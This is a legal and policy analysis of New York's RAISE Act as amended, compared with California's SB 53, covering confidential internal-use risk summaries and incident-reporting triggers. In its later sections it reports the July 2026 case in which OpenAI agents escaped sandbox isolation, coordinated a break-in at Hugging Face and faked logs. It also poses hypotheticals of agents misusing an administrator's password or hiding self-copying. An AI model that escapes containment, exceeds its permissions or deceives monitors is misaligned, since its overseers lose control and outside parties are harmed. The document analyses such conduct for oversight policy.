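The schedule is the most useful change. A company that thinks one summary a year is enough can inform California in writing, and the state could object only that a year isn't reasonable. In New York, the company has to ask the Office, and it must keep filing every three months if the Office refuses or doesn't answer. Delaney and colleagues call the two laws substantially identical, which is true of most of the text but not of the schedule.

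Because the Office must agree, it also has some influence over the contents. It could accept a summary every six months from a company that promised to file an extra one whenever staff began using a much more capable model. Many companies would probably agree, since quarterly filings about an unchanged model are tedious to write. The Office can't use this clause to demand monthly summaries, although it may consider further reporting requirements under section 1429.

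California has been taking summaries through an online portal. The public page on the law from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists two kinds of confidential submission: periodic summaries and reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also make. The page repeats the statutory sentence that creates the duty to submit summaries, but it includes no template or explanation of how much detail a summary needs.

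A large developer on the default schedule should have sent California three summaries by December 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many the state has received. This is unsurprising because the system is confidential, and it isn't evidence that companies have failed to file.

### The public-records exemption

New York's Freedom of Information Law, article 6 of the Public Officers Law, lets anyone request records from a state agency. Section 1422(6) of the amended text exempts critical safety incident reports from that law, along with reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to" section 1421. But the duty to send the state reports of those assessments is in section 1422, not section 1421.

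The likely cause is a copying error. California's duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code, which also requires a framework. SB 53's exemption correctly refers to that section. New York's counterpart is section 1421, but the drafters seem to have moved the duty to section 1422, beside the rules on how the Office receives the summaries, and left the exemption referring to section 1421.

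A publisher of the code can flag the odd reference in a note but can't correct it, because both houses passed the same wording. The Office can't correct it by regulation either, because the Freedom of Information Law recognises exemptions made by statute.

Suppose a journalist asks the Office in 2027 for every summary it has received. The journalist could argue that the exemption covers only reports under section 1421, that these summaries come under section 1422, and that New York courts read exemptions narrowly. The Office would have two good replies:

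- The journalist's reading would leave this part of the exemption with nothing to do, and courts avoid that result, particularly when the mistake is as plain as a wrong section number.
- The wording may not be a mistake. "Pursuant to" could describe the assessments and not the report, since a developer assesses internal-use risk under the framework that section 1421 requires.

The second reply is clever but a little strained, because earlier in the same sentence "pursuant to" describes how a developer submits an incident report. The first reply should be enough. The Act also requires a confidential way to submit summaries and limits who may see them, and both rules would make little sense if anyone could obtain the documents with a written request.

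If the Office lost anyway, it could still withhold particular passages under the Freedom of Information Law's general exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger safety or computer security. A journalist might then get a summary with the security details blacked out, which is roughly how the Act treats a published framework.

Another clause makes the literal reading stranger still. Under section 1422(5), any "report" that the Office sends to another governmental entity is exempt. On the journalist's argument, the copy of a summary that the Office forwarded to the attorney general could be secret while the original in its own files was public. (A determined journalist would add that the sentence before this one mentions "reports or summaries", so that an exemption for a "report" leaves summaries out. But section 1422(2) itself uses "reports" for documents about internal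 use, so the drafters weren't using the two words with much care.)

The error may affect the companies more than the courts, because a lawyer who sees even a small chance that a summary will become public will advise the client to put less in it. Changing one section number would remove that reason for caution. The Office can recommend amendments in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

### Two proposals for what a summary should contain

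Since the Act doesn't specify what the summary must contain, researchers have suggested what companies should write. Delaney and colleagues propose that before staff start using a substantially more capable or riskier model, the company should make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe to use. The safety case would have to deal separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. For each threat, the company would consider whether the model or the insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

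| | Evidence about the model | Evidence about insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Tests of its skill at AI research and hacking, and of whether it can hide its reasoning | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Its behaviour when it appears to have an unwatched chance to act against the company, and past misbehaviour | Background checks, breaches of security rules and numbers of staff flagged as concerns |
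| Opportunity | Its permissions, the share of its code that goes into use without human review, and how often monitors catch bad behaviour | How many people have each kind of access, and how the company logs their use |

The three kinds of argument don't last equally well. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments from a lack of opportunity need to be checked by regularly trying to break the safeguards. They think motive will matter most in the long run, when a model deeply embedded in a company's systems has both the skill and the access to do serious damage. But motive is hard to measure, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

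Their schedule depends on risk as well as fixed dates. If new evidence undermines the existing safety case, the company should update it within 14 days. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up, and it can be brief if little has happened. Under a rule like this, a regulator would have heard about Mythos Preview around the time staff began using it, regardless of the filing dates.

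Delaney and colleagues would accept a safety case showing that internal use doesn't pose meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems. This part of their proposal fits New York's law badly, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk makes no such comparison, apart from an exclusion for information that people can get elsewhere. If the public models were already dangerous, an in-house model could pass the comparison and still pose a foreseeable and material risk of mass deaths.

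Charnock and colleagues ask mostly for facts. Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company would report how an in-house model relates to its public ones, for example, what share of its internal computing goes to in-house models and whether it has tried to get a model to fool its own monitors. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. For a company unwilling to answer everything, they give priority to four items:

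- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to in-house models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is the best of the four. If a company reports that experts reviewed 80% of these changes in one quarter and 30% two quarters later, an official with no training in machine learning can see the drop and ask about it. The official could miss the same drop in a well-written safety case if it appeared in a paragraph about improved automated review.

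Facts need interpreting, though. A company might review fewer changes because its new monitoring catches more errors than tired engineers did, but it would take an argument to show whether this was so. The Charnock list also covers insiders in less detail. It includes who has access and what rules they work under, but nothing like the other proposal's evidence on staff vetting or on whether an employee could get more help with a weapon from the in-house model than from a public one.

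A sensible template for the Office would combine them, requiring the same short set of figures from every company each quarter and a full safety case whenever a company starts using a much more capable model. The burden seems manageable, though Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it in detail. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its in-house models.

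### What METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest

Anthropic already publishes far more about internal use than section 1422(2) requires. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has over 60 pages on whether its models, including one known only as Model 2, might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The argument is much like the one in the first proposal. It covers whether the models could act covertly, then whether they are misaligned, and then whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent the harm.

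METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

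This supports separating means, motive and opportunity. The reviewers accepted the argument from means but doubted the other two, so their agreement might not survive the next big improvement in the models. A regulator who read only that the risk was low would miss this, the most important fact about the assessment. But the support is weaker than it looks, because Delaney and colleagues took the three factors from unpublished METR work, and METR's own reviewers were likely to find them useful.

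The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Summaries leave out examples, but both proposals would restore some of them by having the summary include past misbehaviour or the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards. The Office should insist on these before almost anything else.

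Still, Jurkovic and colleagues based what they called a "relatively lightweight" review solely on that internal report, and even a document of this length left them unsure. The Office seems unlikely to do better with a few pages. When METR later had broader access, it questioned one of the company's specific judgements. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company's summary of its own conclusions would not reveal this kind of disagreement.

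Outside review can also improve the document. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. New York's Act doesn't assign anyone to review the summaries in this way.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. No template would have produced that information, because Anthropic didn't know about the vulnerabilities. Some companies arrange such checks voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents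 used inside developers.

### Confidential or public

The case for secrecy is clearest for insider threats. A description of which staff can copy a model's weights, and what the logs don't record, would help a spy, so Delaney and colleagues would put this material in a separate confidential annex. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving model might read a published account of its own monitoring. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company learned a rival had moved much of its computing to in-house research, it might hurry to do the same.

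Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. If everything a safety team wrote became public, managers would have a reason to commission fewer assessments, and New York's clause requires no summary when a company has made no assessment.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so companies and outside scientists need to see the evidence and not just somebody's verdict on it. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Cotra also argues that social and legal barriers make it hard for rival companies to exchange details in private, and that they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. Outside scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but wouldn't share the profits of going faster, so they may weigh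 the risks differently. Publication also lets people judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

A summary in the Office's files does none of this, and employees can't check it. An engineer who knows that the monitoring was switched off for a week can't report a false summary they have never seen. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use against them later. That is plausible for a public document, but the summary isn't public.

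New York goes too far in keeping the whole summary confidential. The Act already lets companies redact a framework and requires them to explain the redactions. It could have treated the summaries the same way, with staff access and security details withheld and the main findings published. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish redacted versions of their confidential reports, which the Act does not prohibit.

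### Sharing summaries with other states

Secrecy from the public need not mean that only one agency sees the summaries.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, a Lawfare article, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. New York is well placed to try this because the Office is part of the state's financial regulator.

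The Act's wording supports the claim that New York needs no new law. Section 1422(5) lets the Office send summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion and doesn't limit those entities to New York agencies. The Office may weigh the need for coordination, the severity of the risk and the danger to trade secrets or security. It must consider sending summaries to the attorney general where appropriate, but it doesn't have to send them to anyone.

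Sharing would most help states that have no frontier-model law of their own. It could also expose inconsistencies, for example if a company told New York that an in-house model had no access to the company's training systems but told California that it did.

The main difficulty is keeping the summary secret after it leaves New York. The exemption in section 1422(5) applies to New York's Freedom of Information Law, and New York can't exempt a document from another state's records law. A state without a frontier AI law would probably have to rely on its general protections for trade secrets and security. The Office could reduce the risk of disclosure by signing agreements with recipients before sharing a summary, or by letting officials read it on the platform without keeping a copy. Some states' laws might treat even a summary viewed this way as a public record.

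California might not be able to share its internal-use summaries with New York, even if New York shares its own. SB 53's clause on sharing covers incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention these summaries, so California has no express power to send them.

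## Which in-house incidents must be reported

Both texts also require developers to report certain incidents within days, because a quarterly summary can reach the state long after something has gone wrong. They differ most in which incidents count. The original text required developers to report an event if it gave evidence that a critical harm had become more likely. The amended text requires them to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it has killed or injured somebody.

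### Safety incidents in the original text

Section 1420(13), in the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed, defined a safety incident as a known case of critical harm or an event of one of these kinds:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something that no user requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of a technical or administrative control
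- unauthorized use of a frontier model

An event on this list counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It didn't have to injure anyone, and the model didn't have to be for sale.

The item on autonomous behaviour is very broad. An agent asked to fix a failing test may open 50 files and rewrite a script that the programmer never mentioned. An automated training run may have no user at all, so arguably everything the model does is unrequested. The item on unauthorized use is nearly as broad, since it would cover an employee who borrowed a colleague's login for personal writing. Only the condition about evidence excluded such events.

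That condition doesn't specify what the risk has increased from. The event itself may have to raise the risk, as when a thief gets a copy of the weights, or it may only have to reveal an existing risk, as when an agent gets past a barrier the company thought was secure. The broader reading is better, because evidence usually reveals a fact without creating it. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a very similar list but covered only an incident that "demonstrably increases" the risk, and New York's drafters chose different words. The broader reading matters more for in-house models, where an incident may be the first sign that a model can do something its tests missed.

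The evidence had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but any increase was enough. An in-house model emailing everyone's salary to the whole company, for example, would not have counted because it would not have affected that risk.

The sponsor described the duty in similar terms in a June 2025 New York State Senate press release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. It gave two examples of what companies would have to disclose: the theft of a dangerous model and a model behaving dangerously. Either could happen with a model that has not been released.

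### Whether only deployed models counted

Section 1421(4) required a large developer to disclose each safety incident "affecting the frontier model", but didn't specify which model that was. A developer could have argued that the phrase refers back to section 1421(1), which lists duties that apply "before deploying a frontier model" and then calls that model "the frontier model". On this reading, a developer wouldn't have had to report the theft of a model that it was still training and had no plans to deploy.

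"The frontier model" more naturally means whichever model the incident involves. The reporting duty doesn't mention deployment, and the duty just before it requires an annual review of the safety plan that takes account of all the developer's frontier models. A legislature worried about stolen weights would also have had little reason to delay the reporting duty until staff had started using the model to write product code.

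Even if a court had accepted the developer's argument, few in-house models would have stayed exempt for long, because the original text treated in-house use as deployment. The argument would have applied only to models that the developer had used solely for training and evaluation. This group is small, but it can include a company's most capable model.

The word "affecting" causes a smaller problem. A theft affects the model, but an agent that breaks into another company mostly affects the other company. Since the definition expressly includes a model's own behaviour, "affecting" has to mean something like "involving".

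The amended text avoids both difficulties, because its reporting duty extends to critical safety incidents that involve any of the developer's frontier models, deployed or not.

### Critical safety incidents in the amended text

Section 1420(4), in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
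- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Theft of a model's weights is reportable if it causes even one minor injury, but copying a file rarely injures anybody. If a thief steals weights in March and uses them to attack a hospital in November, the theft becomes reportable in November, eight months after the state could have started helping to find the thief. The injury requirement also treats similar thefts oddly differently. A burglar who breaks a guard's arm while taking a drive full of weights has arguably caused a reportable incident, but a hacker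 who copies the same weights from another country has not.

The clause on loss of control has the same condition, and the Act doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose an in-house agent escapes supervision and destroys $900 million of computing equipment. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is too small for a catastrophic risk to have materialized, so the developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the company.

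The clause on catastrophic harm may have a gap. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen didn't result from one. A court would probably resist this argument, because it would excuse developers from reporting the most surprising disasters. If the disaster involved loss of control and injured someone, the developer would have to report it anyway.

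Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm. The deception clause suits internal use well, because developers can monitor a model most closely in-house, and the model also has the most opportunity there to interfere with the monitoring. The deception doesn't have to succeed, but it must be directed at the developer, so the clause doesn't cover an in-house agent merely for tricking an outside supplier into revealing a password.

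The deceptive technique must also be used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests a purpose, and purpose is hard to establish for a model. An agent that falsely reports running a test could be trying to avoid scrutiny or could have made an ordinary mistake. At first, only the developer has the logs that might help show which.

### Deadlines and what a report contains

| | Original text | Amended text | SB 53 |
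| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | The attorney general and the homeland security division | The Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
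| Does the report cover internal use? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the main improvement on California's rule for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, explains. The extra 12 days could matter a great deal after a theft of model weights that has already led to injuries.

Under both New York texts, the reporting period can start at either of two moments. In the amended text, these are when the developer determines that an incident has occurred and when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The period should start at the earlier moment. If a developer could use the later one, it could spend a month investigating before it "determines" anything. The clause on reasonable belief would then never set the deadline, because a company that has determined that an incident occurred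 already has reason to believe it.

The 24-hour rule is less useful than it looks. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but theft and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone has already been hurt. Suppose a company learns that terrorists have stolen a model's weights and plan to use them tomorrow. The rule doesn't apply, because the theft hasn't injured anyone yet. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the Act wouldn't require it to.

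When the rule applies, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, and must still report to the Office within the usual 72 hours.

Under either version of the Act, a report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies and briefly describe it. Under the amended version, the report must also state whether the incident was "associated with internal use" of a frontier model. That would let the Office count in-house incidents separately in its annual public report, which must contain anonymized totals. But since the Act doesn't define internal use, a developer might answer "no" for an incident that began in a safety test, reasoning that testing a model isn't using it. "Associated with" is a loose phrase, and the Office could clarify on the form whether such incidents count.

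The amended text also lets members of the public report incidents, which the original text didn't provide for. A company that discovers an intrusion by somebody else's model could use this route, if it can work out whose model it was. The Office may choose whether to review these reports.

The sponsor's December 2025 press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), listed wider access to incident reports among the ways New York goes beyond California, but developers have to report the same events in both states.

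### Four events inside a company

The table applies both New York texts to events involving an unreleased frontier model. Nobody is injured in any of them.

| What happens | Original text | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee copies the model's weights and sells them | Report, if the model is capable enough to be dangerous in the buyer's hands | No report |
| A coding agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter the training cluster | Probably report | No report, unless it was deceiving the developer |
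| A faulty update gives all staff access to a version without safety filters for a weekend | Probably no report, if the logs show no misuse | No report |
| A research agent falsifies its logs to hide an attempt to copy itself to another server | Report | Probably report |

Under the original text, whether the developer must report the stolen weights depends on what the model can do. If anyone could already download an equally capable model, the developer could argue that the theft hadn't increased the risk of critical harm. That argument would fail if the model were much more capable than anything public. Under the amended text, the developer might have no duty to file an incident report even if it knew who had bought the weights.

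The agent with the password exceeded its permissions. If it searched for that password after the system had refused it entry, the company would have learned that the model gets around security barriers when they obstruct a task. That is reasonably good evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, particularly in a training cluster, where the model could affect its successors. It would be little evidence of such a risk if the agent had only opened one extra folder because somebody had configured the system badly.

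Under the amended text, the case depends on whether the agent was deceptive. An agent that uses an administrator's password makes the logs wrong, because they record the administrator as the user. If the agent used the password only because it worked, the false record was a side effect, and it would be hard to argue that the agent used the password to subvert monitoring. If it chose that account because nobody checked it, the developer should take the incident much more seriously.

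A broad rule could create paperwork for events like the faulty update. A control failed, but the company would have to decide whether the failure was "critical" and whether a weekend of unused access was evidence of anything. Missing logs would change the answer because the company could no longer rule out that somebody had used the unfiltered model to plan an attack, although they would still be weak evidence that anyone had.

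Only the agent that falsifies its logs is likely to require a report under both texts. The amended text still requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it matters what the agent was hiding. An agent that conceals an attempt to copy itself is much more likely to meet that requirement than one that conceals having skipped a tedious test.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Narayan reports that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and coordinated the attack. About 1,200 agents found a shared message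 board and 700 joined in, according to Mission Local's account of an independent report by METR. Some of them faked parts of their activity logs.

Neither version of the RAISE Act was in force, but the incident is a good test of both, assuming the models met the Act's thresholds and had the necessary connection to New York.

Under the original text, OpenAI would very probably have had to report this incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the company had told the models to hack but hadn't told them to leave their sandbox. Leaving it was autonomous behaviour beyond the request, and the failure to keep the agents isolated was also a critical failure of controls. The damage was far less than a billion dollars, but the original text required only evidence of increased risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an unsupervised break-in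 is strong evidence that models could commit a much more harmful crime of the same kind.

Calling this an evaluation wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the original text's exception for evaluation applied to deployment, not to safety incidents. The company could have tried the argument about "the frontier model" if it had used the research model only in tests. But KQED reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI described only the other, more capable model as pre-release. If Sol was already available to customers, its part in the attack was reportable on either reading.

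It is less clear when the 72 hours would have begun. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test. OpenAI has also acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or responded. A regulator would have needed that information to enforce the deadline.

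The hack clearly falls outside most of the amended definition, because it caused no reported injuries and no catastrophic harm. The remaining criterion is deception, and California has already taken a position on it under SB 53, whose definition has the same wording as New York's. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under that law.

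KQED goes further and says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is probably wrong. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the exclusion covered every safety test, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would have no effect.

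The clause concerns deception of the developer, whereas a hacking test is meant to elicit deception of the target. This weakens a reply OpenAI could make, that a hacking test is bound to elicit deception because hacking involves it. The exclusion fits an earlier case better. KQED describes a researcher challenging an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, so the exercise was meant to get the model past the developer's barriers. However, the model went further than the researcher had asked, and the exclusion might not cover the extra steps.

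If the exclusion doesn't apply, the faked logs matter most. Faking a log is a deceptive technique, and logs are a basic part of monitoring. OpenAI might say that the agents faked the logs to hide cheating on a test, not to escape its control. That distinction seems weak, because the cheating included leaving the test environment, and the logs were how OpenAI could have noticed.

A stronger argument for OpenAI would be that the deception didn't demonstrate a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and OpenAI already knew that its models could hack. But the incident combined deception with two kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without human oversight and evading the developer's control. OpenAI may have known before July that its models could hack, but it evidently didn't expect them to organize and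 hack another company.

The incident was probably reportable under the deception clause once OpenAI knew about the logs. Snow's remark is the nearest thing to official guidance, but he made it more than two weeks before METR's report appeared in late August, and in the part that Mission Local quotes, he doesn't say which condition the incident failed to meet. His office later said, correctly, that SB 53 isn't intended to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable, but that doesn't explain why an incident in which models faked their logs didn't count. New York's Office will have to decide for itself, but for now a developer that decides not to file can rely on California's position.

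*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was, by contrast, reportable under the European Union's AI Act, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. The article also warns that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable under the Act.

### Whether the trigger should be narrower or broader

The first argument for the amended trigger is that the original text would have produced too many reports. A large developer may run thousands of agents at once, and agents often do unexpected things. With penalties in the millions of dollars, a cautious lawyer would have reported anything doubtful. The Office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026, and a small staff could easily miss a report of stolen weights among a thousand about misplaced files.

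An injury is also easier to establish than an increase in risk. Under the original text, a company had 72 hours to decide whether a strange event was demonstrable evidence of a greater chance of mass death, and its own experts might have disagreed. Because the amended act uses California's definition, a company has to make this kind of judgement only once and can send much the same report to both states. The benefit is limited, because the deadlines still differ and the company has to meet New York's.

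However, the narrow trigger leaves the state uninformed about near misses. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to disclose it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, notes that after July other firms identified similar incidents that they hadn't previously discovered or disclosed. Mission Local reports that Anthropic's and Meta's systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

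A broader duty would have covered incidents that companies knew about and kept to themselves. Incidents that nobody had noticed would still have gone unreported, and the duty could even discourage a company from looking for them, because the time limit for reporting starts when the company learns of a problem.

The injury condition also fits badly with the amended text's opening findings, where the legislature wrote that timely reports enable the government to "monitor effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A dangerous capability usually becomes visible before it kills someone, but under this definition the state may not hear about it until after a death. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when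 SB 53 passed.

The public found out about the July attack because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. California's attorney general began an investigation and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the agents had broken into a less watchful company, or stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the state might not have known there was anything to investigate.

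Several people who know California's SB 53 well now want more reporting under it. After the incident, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

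New York State Senator Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a bill in late October that they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would require companies to disclose significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. This would nearly restore the original text's focus on increased risk, and the word "significant" should exclude some trivial reports.

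The July draft of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, is simpler. It copies the four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control. It keeps the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines and requires developers to say whether internal use was involved. Removing the injury condition also fixes the 24-hour rule, because a theft would count as a critical safety incident from the start. If terrorists stole a model's weights and planned to use them the next day, the developer would have to tell the police.

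The draft is right about theft, because thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough that reporting all of them wouldn't burden anyone, although "unauthorized access" would also include an engineer who opened the wrong directory. It is too loose on loss of control, which it doesn't define either. An agent that keeps running for two minutes after somebody tells it to stop is arguably out of control, and a large developer could have many such cases in a week. The original text's condition about evidence of increased risk would work well here, because it would exclude the slow agent but include the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

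If Congress passed the draft in this form, New York could receive reports of thefts and losses of control that had injured nobody, without amending its own Act. Section 1422(8) lets the Office designate a federal law whose incident reporting is equivalent to New York's or stricter, and Counsel Stack's copy of the California code has a similar provision. A developer could then satisfy New York's reporting duty by following the federal rules, which it would have to follow anyway, but it would have to send the Office a copy of every incident report those rules required.

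## Which developers and in-house models the Act reaches

The duties in both texts, including incident reporting, apply only to certain companies and models. The amendments replaced a test based on a developer's spending with one based on its revenue, and they changed the definition of a frontier model. Both texts also require a connection to New York State. They word this condition identically, but it works differently for models used only inside the company.

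### From training costs to revenue

The New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in "compute costs" on training such models. The spending could be spread over any period, and the developer's sales didn't matter. Companies had to value computing at the average published rates for American cloud services when training began, so a company couldn't lower its total by owning its chips or getting them cheaply from an investor. Only the final training run of each model counted, which left out failed runs and experiments. Each company estimated its own costs.

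The amended text defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

This change matters most for a company that releases no models. Suppose such a company has spent a billion dollars on training and earned no revenue. Under the original text, the pre-deployment duties and the ban on unreasonable risk would have applied once its staff used the model for ordinary work. Under the amended text, the company must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a frontier AI framework or have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve an injury, so the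 state could go years without hearing from the company. The duty to report incidents is also weak, because the civil penalties section covers only large frontier developers.

The revenue test also applies with a delay. If the company launches a product in February 2028 and earns $3 billion that year, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. For most of 2028, it could be one of the biggest AI companies in the world without needing a plan for its in-house models.

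For models used in-house, spending on training was a better test than revenue, because the risk from in-house use doesn't depend on having customers. Auditors check revenue, and a revenue test spares young companies some paperwork, but a company that can pay $100 million for one training run can afford to write a safety plan.

The original text also provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer. The amended text has no such rule. Suppose a hedge fund buys an unreleased model outright and uses it for trading. The seller has deployed the model, so it must produce a transparency report. The fund isn't a frontier developer because it has never trained a frontier model, so it has no obligations to the state over how its staff use the model.

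### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the obvious candidate for a company with a large budget and no sales. It has no revenue and no plans to sell AI products in the near future, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, and Safe Superintelligence expects the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

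The company had raised $7 billion before that deal, 70 times the original text's spending threshold. But its spending on training and the size of its training runs don't seem to be public. It may never have trained a frontier model. According to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, Sutskever has questioned whether scaling up existing methods will be enough, and describes the company's research as focused on neglected aspects of how the brain works. A company with those views might run many small experiments, each far below 10^26 operations, and then neither text would cover it.

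If it has trained a model that meets both texts' definitions, it would have been a large developer under the original text and is an ordinary frontier developer under the amended one. Nvidia's revenue would change its status under the amended text if the two companies were affiliates, but the Act defines affiliates by control. Press reports cited by 智东西 put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion, and investors valued the company at about $30 billion in 2025, so Nvidia probably holds a minority stake. A minority investor can sometimes control a company, for example through special voting rights, but no public information suggests that Nvidia does here.

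*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, an August 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, said a product might be close. If SSI released a frontier model, its transparency report would need only the basic facts until the year after the company's revenue passed $500 million.

### Which models count

The original text counted a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost over $100 million. The amended text drops the cost condition, so it covers more models as computing gets cheaper.

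If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. On a newer chip that is three times as fast and rents for $3 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million. The original text would have covered the model trained on the older chips but not an identical one trained on the newer chips. Under the amended text, the cost of the run does not affect whether the model is covered.

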